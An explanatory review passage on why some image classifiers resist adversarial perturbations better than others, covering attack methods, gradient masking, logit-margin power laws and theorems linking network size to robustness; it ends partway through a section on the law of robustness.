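# Why some neural networks resist adversarial perturbations better than others

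## What adversarial robustness is and how networks are compared on it

Adversarial robustness is a trained classifier's ability to stay correct when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation. Most research uses image classifiers, since pixel values can change considerably before a person notices. The most common labelled datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

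Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every pixel of MNIST test digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, lightening or darkening each one to mislead the network. A network of a type then in common use misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks differ widely in how well they resist such changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same set of attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks from papers that proposed defences. Under attack, the networks' accuracy on the test images ranged from 0% to 59.53%.

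### From pixels to a decision

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if a network with three classes produces logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the network picks the first class.

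Two quantities summarize such an output. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, which is 2 here. The output entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread and is 0.40 here. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability and 1.10 if the three classes shared it equally.

Doubling every logit, to 10, 6 and 0, raises the logit margin to 4 and lowers the entropy to 0.09, so the network looks far more certain. But if the doubling applies to every input, the network classifies every image as before, and an attacker needs the same perturbation to fool it.

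The attacker cares about the input margin, which *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. Computing the logit margin takes one pass through the network, but nobody can compute the input margin of a large network exactly in reasonable time. The size of any perturbation that changes the decision is an upper bound on the input margin.

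A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit change of its input. If the gap between two logits has a small Lipschitz constant, a small perturbation cannot close a large gap. The constant may be global, covering all possible inputs, or local, covering only the neighbourhood of one image.

### Norms, budgets and two pixel scales

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the chosen norm.

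Researchers state ℓ∞ budgets on two scales. Some papers use the integer levels of an 8-bit image, which run from 0 to 255, and others rescale those values to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. The scales are easy to confuse, and doing so changes the budget by a factor of 255. The usual MNIST budget, ε = 0.3, is about 76 levels on the 0-to-1 scale but would be only 0.3 of a level on the 0-to-255 scale.

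The common budgets today are ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is also used, but is less common. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, found 98 published networks on the main public leaderboard for the ℓ∞ setting on CIFAR-10 and 20 for the ℓ2 setting.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) uses adversarial error, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy and adversarial error can rank networks differently. In the tests by Croce and Hein, one CIFAR-10 network had 87.03% clean and 49.25% robust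 accuracy, and another had 80.89% and 43.48%. The first has higher robust accuracy, but the second has slightly lower adversarial error, at 37.41 points against 37.78, because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with.

### The attacks

An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial perturbation. Most attacks described below are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it.

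- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once. It then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
- The one-step least-likely-class attack also takes a single step, but it steps towards the class that the network considers least probable. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used it on ImageNet.
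- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point near the image.
- FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack of Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. It therefore estimates the input margin directly.
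- AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, runs two self-tuning versions of PGD, FAB, and a random search called Square Attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds.

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The attack made a larger difference on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks raised accuracy against them from 27.2% to 74.0% when each pixel could change by up to 4 intensity levels. Almost none of the gain against this weak attack carried over to its repeated version, against which the network trained this way scored 7.5% and the ordinary one 5.5%.

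### Standard and adversarial training

In standard training, an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the average loss on unperturbed examples small. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Adversarial training replaces each example with an attacked one. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a problem with two levels:

minimize over the weights: the average over examples of [ the maximum over allowed δ of Loss(x + δ) ]

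The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the trainer adjusts the network to minimize that maximum. No one can solve the attacker's problem exactly, so PGD approximates the solution. On CIFAR-10 the group used seven PGD steps of 2 pixel levels each, within a perturbation budget of 8. Earlier work trained on a mix of clean and perturbed examples, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) also used such a mix. With an even mix of clean and FGSM examples, Goodfellow and colleagues had cut their network's error on FGSM-perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

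Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and requires a large enough network. The wide CIFAR-10 architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted one fixed class for every input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also concludes from experiments of this kind that network size matters, and reports that standard training left networks of every size with zero accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training also changes the logits, which makes it harder to compare margins between adversarially trained and standard networks.

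### The input margin as a ratio

A short calculation ties most of these quantities together. Take an image x that a network assigns to class c, and pick a rival class j. Let m(x) be the logit of c minus the logit of j. The decision tips over to j when m reaches zero. For a small perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

where ∇m(x), the gradient, lists how fast m changes with each pixel. How far can an attacker push m down with a budget of ε? Under an ℓ∞ budget the answer is easy to see. Every pixel may move by ε, so the attacker moves each one in its harmful direction, and the damage adds up to ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. That sum is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. In general the damage is ε times the size of the gradient in the dual norm, the partner of whichever norm measures the perturbation. ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 pairs with itself. Setting the damage equal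 to m(x) and solving for ε gives the first-order rule:

input margin ≈ m(x) ÷ (size of ∇m(x) in the dual norm)

The attacker targets the rival class for which this ratio is smallest. This is usually the runner-up, and the numerator is then the logit margin.

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derived the rule in this form and trained networks to make the ratio large. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already proved a version that holds without approximation. They draw a ball around the image and divide m(x) by the largest gradient anywhere in the ball, rather than by the gradient at its centre. No perturbation smaller than the result can change the decision, as long as the result does not exceed the ball's radius. *Evaluating the Robustness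 of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same kind of bound, with the local Lipschitz constant in the denominator. Hein and Andriushchenko's local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones, which made their guarantees up to eight times larger.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere and the rule is exact if we ignore the limits of the pixel range. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In a two-class linear model where m(x) is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. An image with a logit margin of 0.6 then has an input margin of 0.6 ÷ 30.72 ≈ 0.0195, or about 5 levels out of 255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower m by 0.0314 × 30.72 ≈ 0.96, which is more than enough to change the predicted class. An image with a logit margin of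 2 has an input margin of about 17 levels, so the same attacker can't change its predicted class.

Moving a single pixel by 8 levels changes m by only 0.0003. Random noise of the same size typically changes m by only about 0.017, because the effects of the individual pixels mostly cancel. The attack works because it makes thousands of tiny changes that all move m in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation for the vulnerability of networks in general, and they demonstrated it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

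A model can have a larger logit margin than another and still have a smaller input margin. If a second linear model has weights of ±0.04 and a logit margin of 4 on some image, its input margin is 4 ÷ 122.88 ≈ 0.033, or about 8 levels. The first model had an input margin of 17 levels with a logit margin of only 2. Attributing a network's robustness to its large logit margins therefore requires checking its gradients too.

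The rule is only accurate over a limited range because deep networks are not linear. Many are piecewise linear, and for these the rule is exact only until the perturbation crosses from one linear piece into another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines out from an image and found significantly more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks behave linearly all the way to the adversarial example, but a weaker objection to using the rule as an approximation for very small perturbations. FAB addresses the problem by reapplying the rule at each step.

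### Gradient masking

Some attacks use a network's gradients to search for perturbations that fool it. Gradient masking occurs when the gradients don't guide such an attack to a successful perturbation, even though one exists, so the network looks more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

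The scale of the logits can cause gradient masking. When the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can't use it to find a perturbation. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was almost completely ineffective. They then divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, and PGD began to work. The cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, had left this network at 79.67% accuracy, while all four together reduced it to 40.22%. Another network's accuracy went from 89.48% to 0.00%. One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and FAB, another of the four attacks, is also unaffected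 by scale.

A training method that only scales up the logits will raise the logit margin, lower the output entropy and weaken a standard PGD attack, all without moving the decision boundary. Someone who measured only margin, entropy and PGD accuracy would find a spurious correlation between confidence and robustness.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to gradients beat attacks with access, random guessing finds perturbations that a gradient attack missed, the success rate doesn't rise with the perturbation budget, and it stays below 100% even when the budget is unlimited. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. That seems right for comparing networks, because a small difference in masking is enough to distort the result.

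### What a fair comparison needs

AutoAttack is now the usual test for comparing networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM, PGD with two different step counts, an attack aimed at logit differences, and AutoAttack, with all perturbations limited to 8/255. But Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can overestimate robustness. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses it, one CIFAR-100 network scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual design lowered that to 42.25%. The network therefore ranks second, behind one with 42.67%.

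Small differences are suspect for other reasons too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omitted FAB from the attack battery and tested on a fixed quarter of the images, and its scores were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which studies a low-compute form of adversarial training, reports 50.45% under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above its strongest published rival. A lead that small is meaningful only if both methods followed the same protocol, as they did there. Without an added safeguard, the paper's basic recipe collapsed in half of its runs, so a single trained network is little evidence about its training recipe, let alone its architecture.

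The training recipe is the hardest thing to hold constant. WideResNets are a family of image networks whose names give their depth and width. In the CIFAR-10 rankings in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, one WideResNet-70-16 is fifth and another is forty-third, while a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 is ninth. These rankings don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks were also trained differently. Some use extra data, such as the top network on CIFAR-100, which trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. To compare architectures, researchers need to train the networks in the same way on the same data, then test them against equally strong attacks with the same perturbation budget.

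### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The argument that many small pushes add up is a decent explanation of why all networks are vulnerable. It does not explain why some are less vulnerable than others, because two networks that take the same 3,072 numbers as input are subject to equally many pushes. An explanation of the difference has to identify something that varies between networks and changes the input margin, whether through the gap between logits, the size of the gradient or the curvature of the network's function between the image and the boundary.

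The budget also determines whether a comparison shows any difference between networks. Under the repeated least-likely-class attack, the standard ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues kept 23.3% accuracy at a budget of 2 levels, 5.5% at 4 and 0.7% at 16. All networks look alike when their accuracy is near zero, so comparing networks with standard training requires smaller budgets or direct estimates of the input margin.

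Researchers have proposed several explanations for why some networks are more robust than others. Cubuk and colleagues argue that a network's vulnerability depends on how often its top two logits are close together, and that adversarial error therefore grows as a power of the perturbation budget. A related proposal, based on output entropy, is that networks trained to be more certain will resist perturbations better. Theorists of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick certain solutions among the many that fit the data, argue that gradient descent finds fragile solutions even when robust ones exist. The superposition account is that features interfere with each other when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions, and that an attacker can exploit this interference. Finally, width, depth, activation functions and the choice between convolutional networks and transformers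 may each affect how sensitive a network is to its input. The evidence comes from theorems about simplified networks, measurements on trained ones, experiments that change a single property, comparisons of architectures under matched training, and surveys of many published networks.

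## How logit margins predict adversarial error

Cubuk and colleagues noticed that networks of very different kinds fail under attack in much the same way. They plotted adversarial error against the perturbation budget and found that, at small budgets, every network they tried followed a power law:

adversarial error ≈ A × ε^B

For the usual attacks, the exponent B relating error to the perturbation budget was close to 1, so halving the budget roughly halves the error. The proposed explanation is that a network's two largest logits are nearly tied on many inputs, so a tiny perturbation can reverse their order.

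### One exponent across many networks

The group stated perturbation budgets on the 0-to-255 intensity scale. On ImageNet, the law holds only for budgets below about 0.2, a fifth of one intensity level. An 8-bit image file cannot store a change that small, yet at a budget of 0.2 every ImageNet network lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy.

For its MNIST experiments, the group randomly sampled thousands of architectures. Some were fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers of 30 to 2,000 units, and others were simple convolutional networks.

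| Networks | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks, with standard or one-step adversarial training | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Sampled MNIST networks, and a linear model | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| Fully connected MNIST network | FGSM measured in ℓ2 | 1.1 |
| Fully connected MNIST network | FGSM | 1.2 |
| Fully connected MNIST network | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
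| Fully connected MNIST network, shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| ImageNet networks | One-step least-likely-class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | One-step least-likely-class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The group assigned random labels to the MNIST digits, trained a network until it had memorized all of them, and attacked it on those same training images. The network had learned nothing that generalizes, but its adversarial error still grew in the usual way, so the law can't depend on a network having learned what digits look like. It can't depend on depth either, because a linear model also fits it.

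"Close to 1" covers some real variation in the exponent. When the budget falls tenfold, the error falls by a factor of 8 if the exponent is 0.9 and 20 if it is 1.3.

### From a gradient step to a threshold

The derivation uses the ℓ2 version of FGSM, which moves the image a distance ε along the gradient of the loss. Sort the logits from the largest, h₁, to the smallest, h_N. Let J be the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel (the Jacobian), and let g list the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Jg, and a small step along it changes the logits by an amount proportional to ε:

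h(x′) ≈ h(x) + ε Γ(x), where Γ(x) = JᵀJg ÷ ‖Jg‖

Each logit therefore moves at its own constant rate, Γ₁ for the first, Γ₂ for the second and so on. The gap between the first logit and the j-th, Δ₁ⱼ = h₁ − hⱼ, shrinks at the rate Γⱼ − Γ₁. If that rate is positive, class j draws level when the budget reaches

ε̂ⱼ = Δ₁ⱼ ÷ (Γⱼ − Γ₁)

The network changes its prediction at the smallest of these thresholds.

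Like the first-order rule for the input margin, this divides a gap by a slope. The rule uses the steepest slope against each rival, while Γⱼ − Γ₁ is the slope in the direction FGSM takes. With cross-entropy loss and an ℓ2 budget, the two slopes agree when the runner-up has nearly all the probability that the top class doesn't, because the loss gradient then points along the gradient of the gap.

The group computed this threshold for every MNIST test image and compared it with the smallest step that fooled the network. The two agreed well for small thresholds but less well for large ones, as expected of a linear approximation.

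Two simplifications turn thresholds for single images into a prediction for a whole dataset. The rates Γ differ from image to image in a complicated way, so Cubuk and colleagues replaced each with its average over the data, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. They also ignored every rival but the runner-up. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at budgets below 50, the runner-up was the first class to overtake the leader. Writing s for the averaged slope, the average of Γ₂ minus the average of Γ₁, they obtained

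share of inputs fooled ≈ P(Δ₁₂ ≤ s × ε)

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution of the logit margin, evaluated at s × ε. For instance, if an average perturbation of one pixel level reduces the logit margin by 10 units, a budget of 0.1 changes the predicted class of every image whose margin is below 1. The formula assumes the network classifies every clean image correctly. No real network does, but the exponent hardly varied with clean accuracy in the tests, so the assumption seems harmless here.

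### Why near ties are common

What remains is the shape of the margin's distribution near zero. Cubuk and colleagues derived it by treating the N logits as independent draws from a single distribution, with density p and cumulative distribution F. The joint density of finding the j-th largest logit at r and the largest at r + Δ is

N(N − 1) × (N − 2 choose j − 2) × F(r)^(N−j) × [F(r + Δ) − F(r)]^(j−2) × p(r) × p(r + Δ)

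The two factors of p are the probability densities of the two logits at their values. The power of F is the probability that N − j logits lie below the lower one, and the bracket is the probability that the other j − 2 lie between the two. The coefficient is the number of ways to assign the logits to these positions.

Integrating over r gives the density of the gap Δ₁ⱼ. When Δ is small, F(r + Δ) − F(r) is about p(r) × Δ, so the bracket contributes Δ^(j−2) and nothing else depends on Δ to leading order:

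density of Δ₁ⱼ ≈ C × Δ^(j−2)

The exponent has a simple origin. For the first and fifth logits to lie within Δ of each other, the second, third and fourth must squeeze into the same space, and each does so with a probability proportional to Δ. Nothing has to fit between the first and the second. With j = 2 the exponent is zero and the density at zero is a positive constant, C. The share of inputs with a margin below some small value then grows in proportion to that value, and

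adversarial error ≈ C × s × ε

For example, if ten logits (C = 10) are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the top two fall within 0.01 of each other in 9.6% of draws, while the top three all do so in only 0.43%.

The group calls this positive density at zero an inherent uncertainty in the predictions of neural networks. For any gap, however small, the top two logits are closer than that on some share of inputs. The phrase can mislead because it refers only to how close the top two logits are, not to how evenly the probabilities are spread over all the classes or whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy. In the abstract of the 2018 workshop version, Cubuk and colleagues omit the phrase and claim only that logit differences have a universal form, which is safer.

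Trained networks matched the prediction well for the top two logits. On every dataset and network, the density of the margin was roughly flat near zero. For the gap between the largest and jth-largest logits, the density rose as a power of the gap, and the exponent increased with j. For large j the exponents were not whole numbers, which the group attributed to correlations between logits. The group also drew five million sets of ten random logits, and near zero these had essentially the same margin distribution as a trained ImageNet network. They interpreted this to mean that training shifts the largest logit enough to classify most images correctly but does not correlate the logits strongly enough to make near ties rarer.

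### Where the measurements leave the theory

The least-likely-class attack, with measured exponents near 2, fits this account poorly. The formula above would give an exponent of N − 1, or 9 on a ten-class dataset, if the attack succeeded only when the lowest-ranked class won. But it succeeds when any wrong class wins, and a step that raises the lowest-ranked logit may also raise or lower the others. The formula gives an exponent of 2 for the third-ranked class, but Cubuk and colleagues measured the attack's exponent and did not derive it. The measurements do show that the exponent depends on the attack as well as the network. A network can have many inputs very close to its decision boundary, and an attack that steps in a poor direction can still fail to push most of them across it.

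The law also fails at larger budgets, where adversarial error levels off as ε grows. The group suggests that a second mechanism takes over there. Some levelling is unavoidable, since adversarial error can't exceed clean accuracy. If an ImageNet network loses 10 points at a budget of 0.2, a linear law predicts that it will lose 100 points at a budget of 2, which is half the budget researchers now normally use on ImageNet. The linear law therefore applies to budgets well below those used in most published comparisons.

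### The same law without logits

The linear law can be derived without assuming that the logits are independent, or anything else about them. Adversarial error under a perfect attack is, by definition, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose input margin lies within the budget ε. If the distribution of input margins is smooth and has density q at zero, the error at a small budget is about q × ε.

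Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved an exact version for problems with two classes:

error under attack = clean error + ε × Per

Here Per is the share of the data that lies on the correct side of the decision boundary but within ε of it, divided by ε. The identity holds for any classifier, distance and data distribution. On its own it adds no information, because multiplying Per by ε just gives back the original share. It becomes informative as ε shrinks. For a smooth boundary and smooth data, Bungert and colleagues expect Per to approach a fixed number, and the error then grows linearly with ε.

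García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already expressed that number as the density of the data added up over the whole decision boundary, a kind of weighted surface area. A classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations if its boundary is long and winding or runs through regions crowded with data. They argued that an adversary with a very small budget changes the best possible classifier in the same way as an explicit penalty on this weighted area would.

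Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove the limit for data whose density may jump. They assume that each class's density is bounded and doesn't oscillate too much, and that the combined density stays above some positive level throughout the region. Their theorem applies to choosing the best boundary, and the limit can behave differently for a fixed boundary. In one example, two classes fill the two halves of a line and meet at a point. If the boundary is exactly at that point, a small perturbation can cause new errors in both classes. If the boundary shifts slightly, it can cause them in only one class, so for small enough budgets the adversarial error grows half as fast, but the shift adds a few clean errors.

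The linear law fails when the density of the data is zero at the boundary. For example, if a dataset has only two points, at −1 and 1, and the boundary is at 0, the adversarial error is zero up to a budget of 1 and 100% beyond it. If the density of input margins near the boundary is instead proportional to the distance from it, the error grows with the square of the budget when the budget is small.

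The independence assumption is therefore sufficient for the linear law but not necessary. The law follows from any smooth joint distribution of logits whose density isn't zero where the top two tie. The exponents that Cubuk and colleagues measured are best read as empirical evidence that data reaches right up to the decision boundaries of trained networks. The network with shuffled labels classified all its training images correctly and could have left an empty strip around its boundary, but its exponent of 1.2 gives little sign of one.

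### Differences between networks lie in the prefactor

The networks all share the same exponent, so it cannot explain why some are more robust. On a log-log plot, they trace roughly parallel lines, with more robust networks lower down. The height of each line depends on the prefactor A, which in this theory is the density of the logit margin at zero times the slope. At a budget of 0.2, the ImageNet networks have errors of 10% to 25%, which correspond to prefactors between about 0.5 and 1.25 per pixel level. An explanation of why some networks are more robust has to account for this 2.5-fold range.

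Explaining adversarial error requires both the density of the margin and the slope. Suppose one network has a density of 0.04 at zero and a slope of 10, while another has a density of 0.08 and a slope of 5. The second has twice as many near ties, but both have an adversarial error of 0.4 × ε. They could even be the same classifier, because halving all the logits of the first gives the density and slope of the second without changing any decisions.

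The scale-free loss that Croce and Hein built for AutoAttack avoids this problem by using a ratio. On a correctly classified image, its size is the gap between the first and second logits divided by the gap between the first and third. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and doubling them gives 4 ÷ 10, also 0.4. Normalizing the margin this way makes comparisons between networks fairer, but the result still doesn't measure how fast the logits change with the input.

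The scale of the logits has to drop out for a geometric reason. The density of the logit margin at zero is essentially a sum over the decision boundary, where each point contributes the local data density divided by the slope of the margin. Multiplying by the slope cancels the division and leaves the weighted surface area of García Trillos and Murray, whose formula contains no logits.

That cancellation also reveals a weakness in the mean-field step. The step requires the average slope over inputs near the boundary, but Cubuk and colleagues used the average over all inputs. The two are equal if slope and margin are unrelated, but they may be related. In the simplified mathematical model that Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) present in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, attacks change the logits more for inputs with large logit gaps.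 If real networks behave this way, the average over all inputs overstates the slope near the boundary. The form would still be linear, but the predicted height would be wrong, perhaps by different amounts in different networks.

Margins alone can rank networks in the wrong order, as measurements by Seguin and colleagues show. They trained the same 18-layer residual network with standard and with adversarial training, three times each. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks had 94.5% clean accuracy and 0% under two of AutoAttack's attacks, while the adversarially trained ones had 74.0% and 41.5%. Yet the adversarially trained networks had much smaller logit gaps, with a distribution that peaked at zero and few gaps above five. Ranking by the number of near ties would therefore make them look less robust. Adversarial training must have reduced the slope, or the curvature on the way to the boundary,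 by enough to outweigh the extra near ties.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) also reports that robust networks are generally less confident, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) finds that adversarially trained networks tend to be under-confident. If "uncertainty" means low confidence, then the most robust networks are often more uncertain, the opposite of what a simple reading of Cubuk and colleagues would suggest.

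Logit margins predict adversarial error much better within a single adversarially trained network. Seguin and colleagues found that inputs with large logit gaps were far more likely to survive attack in these networks, but that a large gap gave no protection in the standard networks. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins in robust networks using perturbed images, which had very small logit margins, as expected for points next to a boundary. Comparing inputs within one network avoids the objection about scale because the overall scale of the logits is fixed. The slope may still vary from input to input, and if it varies a great deal, a large logit margin is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary.

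*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports a one-to-one empirical relationship between the average size of a network's gradients and its vulnerability. This supports the idea that slopes account for much of the difference between networks. But rescaling the logits changes gradients as well as margins, so comparing gradients alone is reliable only if the networks' logits have similar scales. The paper also proves that, before training, the relevant gradient norm grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions for many standard architectures. This implies that the choice among these architectures doesn't by itself affect the initial slope, so differences in slope must develop during training.

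### Errors in noise as a predictor

A later paper with Cubuk among its authors drops logits altogether. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate the distance to the nearest error to how often the network fails when someone adds random noise to the image. For a linear model the relation is exact. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and the noise on each pixel has standard deviation σ, the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of

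d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, the distance is about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale. On a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 numbers, typical noise of that strength has a total length of 5.54. A network that fails on only one noisy copy in a hundred thus has an error more than twenty times closer than the noisy copies themselves.

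Ford and colleagues then checked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction. The prediction is less exact for single images. In one CIFAR-10 example, PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159, while the formula predicted 0.081. In an ImageNet example, the distance was 0.189 and the prediction was 0.246. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, because its errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied.

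The error rate in noise has two advantages over the logit margin as a predictor. It depends only on the network's decisions, so rescaling the logits cannot change it, and it falls as the input margin grows. Adversarial training and training on noisy images each increased both the noise level that a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. A theorem also shows that, for a given error rate in Gaussian noise, a typical noisy image is farthest from the errors when they fill exactly one side of a flat boundary. The five networks that the group tested were already close to that limit, which leaves little room to improve robustness around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. The relation does not explain why some networks have larger input margins, because it leaves open why they make fewer errors in noise.

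### Small budgets and large ones

Even a correct theory of the prefactor would rank networks only at small budgets. A robustness curve plots the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly against the budget, and the prefactor is how steeply the curve starts to fall. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that two such curves can cross and that, for any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust throughout one set and the second throughout the other.

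Among the ImageNet networks tested by Cubuk and colleagues, the ordinarily trained NASNet-A had the best clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.2, it also had lower adversarial error than two networks with one-step adversarial training. The adversarial training helped only at budgets between 0.2 and 32, so someone who judged these defences by the small-budget law would have concluded that they did nothing.

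Such reversals are common among current defences too. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that changing the perturbation budget from the leaderboard's usual value changed the rank of nearly every network. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2 attacks, and on ImageNet all ten networks moved at least two under ℓ∞ attacks. They propose ranking networks by how far their results fall below the best at each budget, across the whole range of budgets.

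## Theorems on how width, depth and parameter count limit robustness

Two networks with the same number of near ties can differ in robustness because their logits change at different rates as the input changes. A network's logits may change quickly because the network is too small. A small network may only be able to fit its training data by changing its output abruptly between neighbouring points, while a larger one can fit the same data smoothly. The law of robustness, a family of theorems, makes this idea precise.

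Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) first stated the law of robustness in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, as a conjecture about networks with a single hidden layer. It concerns n points drawn at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. About n/d neurons are enough to memorize the labels, but according to the conjecture, any network with k neurons that memorizes them has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(n/k). This bound is about √d for the smallest such network, and it takes roughly one neuron per data point to reduce it to a value that does not grow with n or d. With that many neurons a smooth fit is easy, because each point can have its own neuron that is active only in a small cap around it.

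Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. If a model with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy points in d dimensions, then with high probability

Lipschitz constant ≳ √(nd ÷ p)

The symbol ≳ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n points takes about n parameters, and the law implies that fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters.

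### Noise, isoperimetry and bounded weights

The labels must contain some noise, and the model's mean squared training error must be smaller than the variance of that noise by a fixed amount. This is only possible if the model has memorized some of the noise. Without noise, the labels might follow a smooth rule that a small model can express, and no lower bound of this kind could hold.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs. For any function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its output differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres qualify. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions if the number of components is small enough relative to the number of data points.

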